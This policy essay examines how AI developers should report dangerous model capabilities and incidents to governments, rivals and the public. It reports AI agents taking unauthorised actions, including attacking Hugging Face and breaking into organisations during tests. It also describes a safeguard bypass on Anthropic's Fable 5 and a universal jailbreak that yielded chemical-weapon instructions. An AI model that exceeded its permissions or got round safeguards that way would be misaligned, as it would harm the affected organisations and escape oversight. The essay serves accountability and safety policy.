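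In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers tell their rivals when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and that they all pause related work. A developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would stop training it and stop developing or releasing similar models. It would also restrict access to similar models already in use and publish no related research. Other developers would learn of the result from the company or a third party, such as a shared auditor, and pause similar work. The first developer would isolate the model, investigate why it failed and add safeguards. Work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

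The pause could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, contracts with a single auditor, or law. Competition law is a serious obstacle because rivals that agree to stop developing a product may be forming an illegal cartel. Alaga and Schuett suggest passing the news through a third party may reduce this problem.

A pause also makes reporting far more expensive. In the earlier model of disclosure, a company stays silent when its private cost, *C*, is too high. Several months without training would raise *C* enormously, and the company would impose the same loss on all its competitors, who might resent it for reporting. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but most of the disagreement is over what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous. Anthropic's decision in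 February 2026 to give up its pledge to pause suggests how hard a pause is to sustain. A duty to report is more likely to survive if reporting does not automatically trigger a pause.

| Proposal | Who learns of the capability | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible reporting (Kolt and colleagues) | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | Each recipient decides how to respond | Sensitive news spreads widely, and the timing is unsettled |
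| Coordinated disclosure (IAPS) | A government coordinator, then the agencies and companies able to respond | Officials check the result and prepare defences | It needs a skilled office that companies trust |
| Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett) | Other frontier developers | All of them pause similar work until safeguards are ready | It makes reporting very costly and may break competition law |

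### The case for reporting early

Early reporting mainly gives authorities time. Officials who learn of a capability before release can test other companies' models for it, ask companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders more carefully, and warn allied governments. If they learned of it only after release, they would have to do all this while anyone could be using the model.

The longer a company keeps a model to itself, the more time early reporting would give defenders. Companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, according to IAPS's *Scaling Securely*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the gap between a new capability and its announcement is usually three to nine months. Software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero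 reported in 2021, so six months' notice would allow time for many repairs, but three weeks would not. A few months would help little against a new biological weapon if the defence is a vaccine that nobody has developed, although better screening of DNA orders could come sooner.

Before a model is released, the developer is often the only possible source of a warning, because independent researchers and customers cannot test a model they have never seen. An unreleased model can also do harm. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

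The developer also has a conflict of interest. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people without such a conflict should take part in any decision that risks disaster. He doubts that even well-meaning staff can judge the dangers of something they have spent years building. He recalls that while OpenAI was drafting its first Preparedness Framework, a senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release a model in the highest category of risk. The company promised not to release such a model, but its chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers on whether a model was safe enough. Saunders resigned after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, so he is not neutral, but his argument does not depend on those leaders being unusually bad.

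Saunders accepts that fear of leaks can justify some secrecy, but insists that it should not always be a "trump card". He says anyone who relies on it should have a specific threat in mind, based on current intelligence. A company that says "this might leak" would have to explain who might obtain the report and what they could do with it. He also points out that people can seek advice about hypothetical cases without revealing a real one. A developer could ask an agency today what it would do if a model learned to break into power stations, and they could agree on the answer before any such model existed.

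Kokotajlo defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. If a company trained one in secret, he expects a few dozen people would have to judge whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to believe. He thinks they would probably miss a serious fault, and that even if they didn't, they would hold unprecedented power. He therefore wants companies to publish their internal test scores once a model passes certain benchmarks, publish their arguments that it is safe, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers study it under close monitoring.

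He is more confident of the danger than of these remedies, and his forecast is speculative. But his point about who should receive a report also applies to much weaker models. A president who is in on the secret may come to see a whistleblower as a traitor, so a report that goes only to the White House could strengthen the secrecy instead of ending it.

### The case against, and some replies

Companies fear that governments will leak their reports, exposing trade secrets or damaging their reputations. The fear is reasonable, but a developer can limit the damage by leaving out the prompts, the training methods and anything else that would help someone reproduce the capability. The coordinator in the IAPS plan would ask only for what it needed to decide who should respond. But even a bare notice reveals that the capability exists, so leaving out details works best when the developer's own security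 is good.

A duty to report may also lead companies to test less, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. Requiring a serious effort at testing, as the Carnegie Endowment proposes, would help, and outsiders could run some of the tests. Companies also have commercial reasons to find out what their models can do, though a company can learn that its model writes excellent code without testing whether it can hack into a bank. The temptation to avoid such tests grows with the consequences of a bad result, which is another reason not to require a pause after every report.

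False alarms would be common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten companies each test for five capabilities four times a year, giving 200 results, of which four involve a real danger. The tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous cases but also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Officials would receive about 23 reports, of which about 20 would be false. If they repeated the tests behind those reports, with the same accuracy and independent errors, about five alarms would remain and about three would be real. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because a badly designed test can give everyone who uses it the same wrong result.

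An office that expected at least 100 reports could manage twenty false alarms a year, so false alarms are mainly a reason to keep reports confidential and run a second test.

News of a capability may also spur a race. Kokotajlo used to think so, but he now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and that China will find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. His argument is stronger for governments than for companies, because American developers probably know less about one another's work than a foreign intelligence service does, and a smaller company could save months by learning which approach had succeeded. Rivals can usually protect themselves with a description of the danger and the safeguards that worked.

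The risk of military use is harder to address. An agency that learns of a new way to break into computers may want to use it, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract. A developer could reasonably fear that reporting an offensive capability would lead the government to demand the model. Reporting to a civilian agency helps a little, but a president can tell civilian agencies to share what they know. Only a law limiting how officials could use the report would give the company much protection.

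Finally, a government may react abruptly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that a company might now do better to work in secret and risk discovery than to keep officials informed and invite their threats. The events of June 2026 made that argument more plausible.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

When Anthropic introduced its Mythos model earlier in 2026, as Claude Mythos Preview, it restricted access and argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). From then on, officials and the public knew that Anthropic considered the model dangerous, though officials may have learned it privately before then. In the terms of the IAPS proposal, Anthropic gave up secrecy about the capability and relied on controlling access to it.

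Anthropic then built Fable 5 on Mythos, adding safeguards to keep users from accessing the model's hacking abilities. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials therefore knew of the capability and could examine the safeguards before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June.

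Within days, Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, told the government about a way round the safeguards, according to a person close to the White House cited in Tom's Hardware (2026). At least five other companies contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, The Decoder reports. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export-control powers of its kind.

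Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

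Officials, however, maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, said that Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration had played no part.

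The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with the company says officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had never mentioned a national security threat before. The Decoder reports that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily. Some news reports said officials also suspected unauthorised Chinese access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the White House did not raise this with the company.

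An independent test might have settled the main technical question of whether the bypass let people do anything they could not already do with other models. Officials could reply that they had no time for a test if attackers were about to use the technique. The government partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, according to S&P Global. That may mean the danger was smaller than officials feared, or that Anthropic had dealt with it in the meantime.

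The warning came from other companies, so the order is not direct evidence of what happens to a company that reports on itself. Silence would not have protected Anthropic, since outsiders could test Fable 5 as soon as it was public. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so silence is more likely to protect its developer. Fear of a sudden order will therefore most discourage reports about internal models, where authorities depend most on the developer for information.

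Anthropic's openness may also have hurt it. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". He is partly right, because calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising. But if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government restricted the company that had been most vocal about the danger and left a comparable model alone, and other developers could learn from this to say less.

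### How the answer changes

Kolt and colleagues want reports to go to government bodies that can keep secrets, understand the results, act on them and remain independent. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. The bureau has relevant experience, but a developer might hesitate to send bad news to the department that shut down Fable 5 in June. The longer IAPS proposal also considers the government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and notes that companies may worry less about reporting to a body that is not a regulator. Such a body would probably receive more reports, but it would need another agency's help to compel anyone to act.

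Developers could also send the same notice to a congressional committee that already handles classified material. This would partly address Kokotajlo's concern about a secret shared only with the White House, and Saunders argues that the bar for keeping a legislature uninformed should be extremely high. Rivals need to know little more than what kind of capability to test for, and Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the reporting company's name. Once a developer releases a model, the public has a strong claim to know that it has a dangerous capability, but seldom to know how to elicit it.

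The right amount of detail also changes with time. A first notice can be limited to the capability, the test, the company's confidence in the result and who can use the model. That is enough for officials to decide whether to look further, and a leak would do limited damage. If they need to see the prompts or repeat the test, they can do so on the company's premises, which avoids creating another copy that could be stolen.

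The legal limits are probably the hardest to get right. If officials can use any report to justify an immediate ban, companies will have a strong reason to test less rigorously and describe the results vaguely. But a law that barred officials from ever restricting a model because of a report would also be a mistake, since some capabilities may be too dangerous to leave in use. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts. The law could let officials use reports freely to prepare defences, but require them to give written evidence and obtain an independent test before restricting a model. In an emergency they could act first, with an order that expired within days unless a court or an independent panel confirmed it.

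## What makes companies report early and honestly?

A company that finds a serious problem in its own model can report it, or keep quiet and hope nobody else finds out. The law influences this choice by setting a penalty for each. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. The paper finds that self-reporting saves the authority money, because it doesn't have to detect people who come forward, and that those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

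Let *H* be the penalty for hiding an event, *p* the chance of getting caught and *R* the penalty for reporting. A company that cares only about its average costs will report when *R* is no more than *p* × *H*. Suppose *H* is $20 million and *p* is 20 per cent, so that hiding costs $4 million on average. The company reports if *R* is $3 million and stays silent if *R* is $5 million. If *p* falls to 10 per cent, hiding costs $2 million on average and the company stays silent in both cases.

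A government can therefore get more reports by going easier on companies that come forward, going harder on those that don't, or getting better at catching them. With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, staying silent costs a company $200,000 on average, which is probably less than the legal fees that a report would bring.

A company that hides an AI incident may be unlikely to get caught. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered during tests never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Hugging Face did notice, but at first guessed wrong about whose model was responsible. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the federal Super Intelligence Force, wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims itself. "We're not just going to sit around and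 wait," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

In the simple model, the company already knows what happened, but in most of the 2026 incidents the longest delay came before the developer knew. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor, with a separate penalty for failing to monitor.

### Pilots, data breaches and pollution

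On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew on the same approach had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, began to collect the reports instead.

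Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who files within ten days of breaking a rule also avoids a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The FAA can still record the violation. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes names before it adds reports to a public database.

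NASA has received more than two million reports and now receives about 100,000 a year. These numbers show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust the recipient and get something in return. But they don't show how common any problem is, as NASA warns, because pilots choose what to report and several people may describe the same event. A pilot who thinks radar recorded a mistake also has more to gain from filing than one who thinks nobody saw it. The numbers also don't prove that the system prevents crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also got better engines, training and collision warnings in that time.

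Even with immunity, pilots have a strong reason to be careful because they are in the plane. An AI company that releases an agent onto someone else's network doesn't share the danger in the same way. The protection is also for individuals, and a company's lawyers may be harder to reassure than a pilot. NASA's experience is therefore better evidence for a reporting channel that AI researchers and engineers could use themselves than for one that depends on their employers.

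Data breach disclosure laws offer evidence about whether compulsory disclosure reduces harm. American states passed these laws in different years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) compares identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each state's law, using data from 2002 to 2009 and allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

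An effect of about 6 per cent is modest but worth having for a law that mainly requires companies to send letters. The true effect could be larger, because people who receive a letter may be more likely to notice and report a theft, which would raise the number of recorded thefts. The study provides little evidence on whether companies obeyed, and none on rare disasters. It does support telling the affected parties, who in this case could cancel a card or watch their accounts. None of the three state laws on AI incidents requires companies to tell the affected parties.

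The closest evidence about companies reporting their own violations comes from pollution. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct them. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that used this policy with others that didn't. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The model predicts both effects, because inspections raise *p* and immunity lowers *R*. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators then paid less attention to the facilities that had disclosed, and that those facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

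Companies that were already improving may have been the most willing to disclose, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) also found that the typical violation companies disclosed was fairly minor compared with those the EPA caught through ordinary enforcement. An AI regulator that offers leniency should expect the same. It may receive many reports of agents trying to open a forbidden website and few of serious failures. The minor reports may still be useful, since small failures can show how a large one might happen, but a large number of them would not show that companies were disclosing everything.

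### GovAI's recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara that the think tank GovAI published in September 2026, applies some of these lessons to AI. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation or internal use. The models behind several of the 2026 incidents were still being tested, so a rule that covered only released products would have missed those incidents.

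Pilots volunteer near-miss reports to NASA in exchange for protection. A developer legally required to report near misses would have to decide which of its agents' many odd actions counted, and could be penalized for deciding wrongly. That would encourage developers either to report many trivial events or to read the rule narrowly. The duty would probably work better if the law punished only the concealment of near misses, and not honest mistakes about what counts as one.

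GovAI also wants companies to preserve specified data and to make it easier to tell whose agent has done something. Both would make a company that hid an incident more likely to be caught. For example, if OpenAI's agent had carried a reliable mark of its origin, Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI as the source from its own logs, and OpenAI would have had less to gain from hiding the incident, had it wanted to. Preserved records would also let an investigator check whether a company's report was honest. But a detailed archive of agents' work is worth stealing and may contain customers' data, so somebody has to decide how long to keep it and who may read it.

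Serious enough incidents and near misses would lead to an independent investigation. OpenAI's voluntary inquiry into the Hugging Face breach left out the company's own response, and EU law doesn't require an outside investigation. Independence is hard to arrange when the company chooses and pays the investigator. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A panel that advised Governor Newsom recommended in November that California license auditors and consider having state officials assign them to companies.

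People are more candid with investigators whose conclusions don't decide who pays. Nobody may use a US National Transportation Safety Board report on the cause of a plane crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case from other evidence. Investigators of AI incidents could work under the same rule.

GovAI also recommends that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check they have done so and share the lessons across the industry, and that governments try a safe harbour, meaning a promise of reduced liability or penalties for those who report in good faith. A trial seems right, because evidence from other fields proves little about AI companies. To learn much from it, a government would need some measure of what companies were still hiding. Auditors could, for instance, search a random sample of each company's records and compare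 the incidents they found with those the company had reported.

### The task force's advice of November 2026

In October, the Super Intelligence Force threatened companies with legal liability. Its leader, Jay Clayton, said of a product that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," MeriTalk reports. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as embracing liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on judging companies' compliance, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

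The Super Intelligence Force changed its approach on 12 November, when officials at a White House meeting advised government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next twelve months, and possibly longer. Bloomberg reported this from an unnamed official, and Shorouk News relayed the report in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The officials thought agencies were judging companies by standards that might be out of date, and that fear of punishment could stop companies from sharing important information.

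Reports of the meeting disagree about who would benefit. According to Bloomberg, the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story based on a spokesperson's statement, says officials discussed protecting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks and vulnerabilities. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for companies that suffer attacks because AI has overwhelmed their defences.

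A bank that an AI agent has broken into is a victim, and fining it for defences that were reasonable a few months earlier would do little good. The agent's developer caused the harm, so relieving it of penalties needs a stronger justification. Their reports are also useful for different reasons, because the bank can describe what the agent did, but only the developer can explain why.

As reported, the relief also doesn't depend on whether a company comes forward, which could defeat its purpose. Suppose the company in the earlier example also suffers $1 million in bad publicity if the news gets out. That is certain if it reports, but only 20 per cent likely if it hides.

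| Legal relief | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3m + $1m = $4m | 20% of ($20m + $1m) = $4.2m | Report |
| Penalties halved for everyone | $1.5m + $1m = $2.5m | 20% of ($10m + $1m) = $2.2m | Hide |
| Penalties halved only for companies that report | $1.5m + $1m = $2.5m | 20% of ($20m + $1m) = $4.2m | Report |

Halving everyone's penalties reduces what a company expects to lose by reporting, but the company would then expect to lose even less by staying silent. The numbers are invented, and with some other numbers halving everyone's penalties would not affect the company's choice. Reducing penalties only for companies that report always favours reporting, so agencies should prefer that approach.

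The advice also isn't binding, and by early December apparently no agency had announced a policy that followed it. Even if federal agencies adopted such a policy, they couldn't stop other people from suing. In the week of 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A company that gave a federal agency a candid account would still have to worry that Bonta or a customer's lawyers might obtain it. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what failed and what the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

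Companies may soon lose some existing protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor for digital threats in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, and it supports sharing information about those threats. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act was due to expire in December.

### Does leniency reward negligence?

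In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, a company that reports pays about as much as it would have expected to pay by hiding, so it has as much reason as before to prevent the harm. Full immunity removes that reason. In the example, the legal cost of causing an incident falls from $3 million to nothing, so a company could skimp on its safeguards and avoid liability by reporting each failure.

AI companies have sought broad protection from liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and OpenAI later withdrew its support. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign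 group, makes a similar objection to a Senate proposal, asking why senators would limit technology companies' liability, and states' power to take action against them, when AI is making data less secure.

Regulators usually attach conditions to leniency. The EPA gives its full penalty discount only if a company finds the violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. The discount doesn't apply to repeated violations or to those that cause serious actual harm. The EPA may still claim any money the company saved by breaking the rules. This last condition would suit AI well. A developer that released a model early by skipping a security review, then reported it, could escape punishment but lose the profit from the early release, though regulators would find that profit hard to calculate.

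A safe harbour can also protect a company's report without protecting the conduct it describes. Under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report, and the report cannot be used as evidence in court. A regulator or victim who learns of the underlying events from server logs or witnesses can still act. For an AI incident, a company might lose this protection if it knowingly left out something important, which would give it a reason to report honestly as well as quickly.

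These limits make the offer less attractive. A company that isn't sure whether a regulator will call its mistake "reckless" can't count on the safe harbour, and its lawyers may advise silence. The conditions should therefore depend more on facts the company can verify when it reports, such as the date of discovery, than on disputable judgments about its state of mind. The safe harbour should not limit a company's duty to compensate victims. Clayton told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected, and it would be odd if reporting an incident excused a company from doing so.

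Who receives the report matters as much as the terms. Pilots trusted NASA partly because it was not the regulator. The obvious equivalent for AI is the Commerce Department centre that tests models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who say the government has asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. Some people think closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence, but it would also make it harder for a company to believe that a confidential report would stay a technical matter.

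Hoefer reports that the Super Intelligence Force chose Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, to design its reporting process. That may make sense for reports of foreign attacks. But Anthropic lost its government customers in February after a dispute with the same department, so it might hesitate to describe its models' most dangerous behaviour to officials there.

### Employees

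Employees can report what their managers would rather hide. Suppose 30 people at a company know about an incident, and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling an authority, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them tells is about 45 per cent. In the earlier example, this would raise the expected penalty for hiding from $4 million to about $9 million. Employees' decisions aren't really independent, because they talk and fear the same boss, but the effect is still likely to be large. But a company can reduce the risk of being reported by telling fewer people. If only five people know, the chance falls below 10 per cent. Need-to-know rules that protect model weights can also reduce reporting, because they limit how many employees learn about an incident.

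California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate, or to sign contracts that stop them from reporting. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee each month on their response, and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

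The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice agents using a forbidden message board may not qualify. Other California law protects any employee who reports what looks like a crime or a breach of regulations, but much dangerous conduct in AI is legal. The law also doesn't protect employees who go to the press. Newsom's panel recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees, widening incident reporting and setting a 48-hour deadline. Legislators could not introduce bills to make these changes before they returned on 7 December.

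The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, covering contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People may go public if they report to an authority and get no adequate response in time, or if they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent. The AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But most people who build frontier models work in the United States, and an engineer in San Francisco who loses their job after reporting to the AI Office may find the directive hard to use.

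The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill many of the gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report dangers to the public or security weaknesses that might let someone steal a model. It would also prevent employers from using contracts to waive these rights. It has not become law. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, sees signs that protection for AI whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports to Congress might win very large majorities after the November elections. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

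Employees may also be partly responsible for what went wrong. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that leniency schemes usually reduce a company's penalty when it reports, and that schemes for employees who report are rare. An engineer who switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline may know more than anyone else about an incident, and would need protection from punishment as well as from dismissal.

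Non-disclosure agreements can scare people out of reporting even when the law protects them. In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. An SEC rule already banned agreements that prevent people from contacting the SEC about possible breaches of securities law, but many AI dangers have nothing to do with securities. Companies could easily add a short clause to every contract saying that nothing in it prevents the signatory from reporting a danger to a public authority.

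### Outside researchers

People outside a company often find its models' flaws, especially jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety research programme, sent xAI a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He used the address xAI gives for such reports and received only an automated reply.

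Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, argue that researchers in this position have few good options. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Probing an AI system for dangerous answers breaks most companies' terms of use, so researchers take a legal risk by admitting they did it. The company may also have a legal reason not to reply, since a record of the warning could later help someone prove that the company was negligent. Ignoring the warning keeps *H* low in the model.

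OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but only if the researcher has been accepted by the company and has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers from revealing jailbreaks without its express consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. The same technique often works on several companies' models, but these terms may prevent a researcher from warning the other companies or a government.

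Security justifies keeping a working method secret until the company has blocked it, and perhaps for longer. But a permanent ban on saying that the flaw existed mostly protects the company's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements would include exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Both do this kind of research and would benefit from better terms, but their proposal is close to how software companies have handled flaws for decades.

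Anthropic has shown that a company can let outsiders disclose flaws in its models. After the government forced it to shut down Fable 5 in June, it opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, where Anthropic's stricter terms still apply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference in terms better than the severity of the risk does. That is plausible, although biological dangers are also harder to fix than software flaws.

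In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, tell every affected developer and the relevant authorities at the same time, and set the date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond. A collection of unfixed jailbreaks would also need very good security.

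## What would a workable rule for an AI developer say?

A workable rule would require a developer to send a short, early notice to an authority and to anyone affected, and would let the developer delay only wider disclosure. The nine clauses below illustrate such a rule. No company has adopted them, and other numbers could be just as reasonable.

Several clauses adapt METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. The template draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and also on California's SB 53. METR does not recommend the template or claim that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level, so a clause's presence in it is not evidence that the clause would work well.

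### An illustrative rule

> **1. Trigger.** The company must report, even if nobody has been harmed, when it has reason to believe that an AI agent has taken, or nearly taken, significant unauthorised action; that a model has shown a dangerous capability on the company's published list; or that someone has stolen, altered or gained unauthorised access to model weights.

The wording on agents adapts the federal definitions of a control incident and a near miss, but it also covers an agent that an attacker has hijacked. The wording on weights follows METR's template. The "reason to believe" test resembles the one in the New York and Illinois laws.

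OpenAI has accepted a similarly broad trigger for publishing cases of misalignment. Under the framework it announced in September 2026, a case can qualify even if it harmed nobody and was not part of a pattern, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework covers every stage from development to deployment.

> **2. Default.** Any employee may flag an event. If the event meets the trigger, the safety officer on duty must send the first notice and needs nobody's approval to do so. If in doubt, the officer sends it.

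The last sentence follows the US intelligence agencies' duty to warn. OpenAI also lets any employee flag a case, but its senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. That process is sensible for choosing what to publish, but it could be too slow for a warning. An officer on duty, like the licensed operator at a nuclear plant, can act in the middle of the night.

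> **3. Recipients.** A named authority receives the full account. An affected organisation receives everything it needs to protect itself. Other developers learn how to detect and fix the problem. The public receives a summary, with a note of what the company left out and why.

METR's template lets a company withhold information from authorities only where the law requires it. According to National Law Review, the federal practices of October 2026 advise developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

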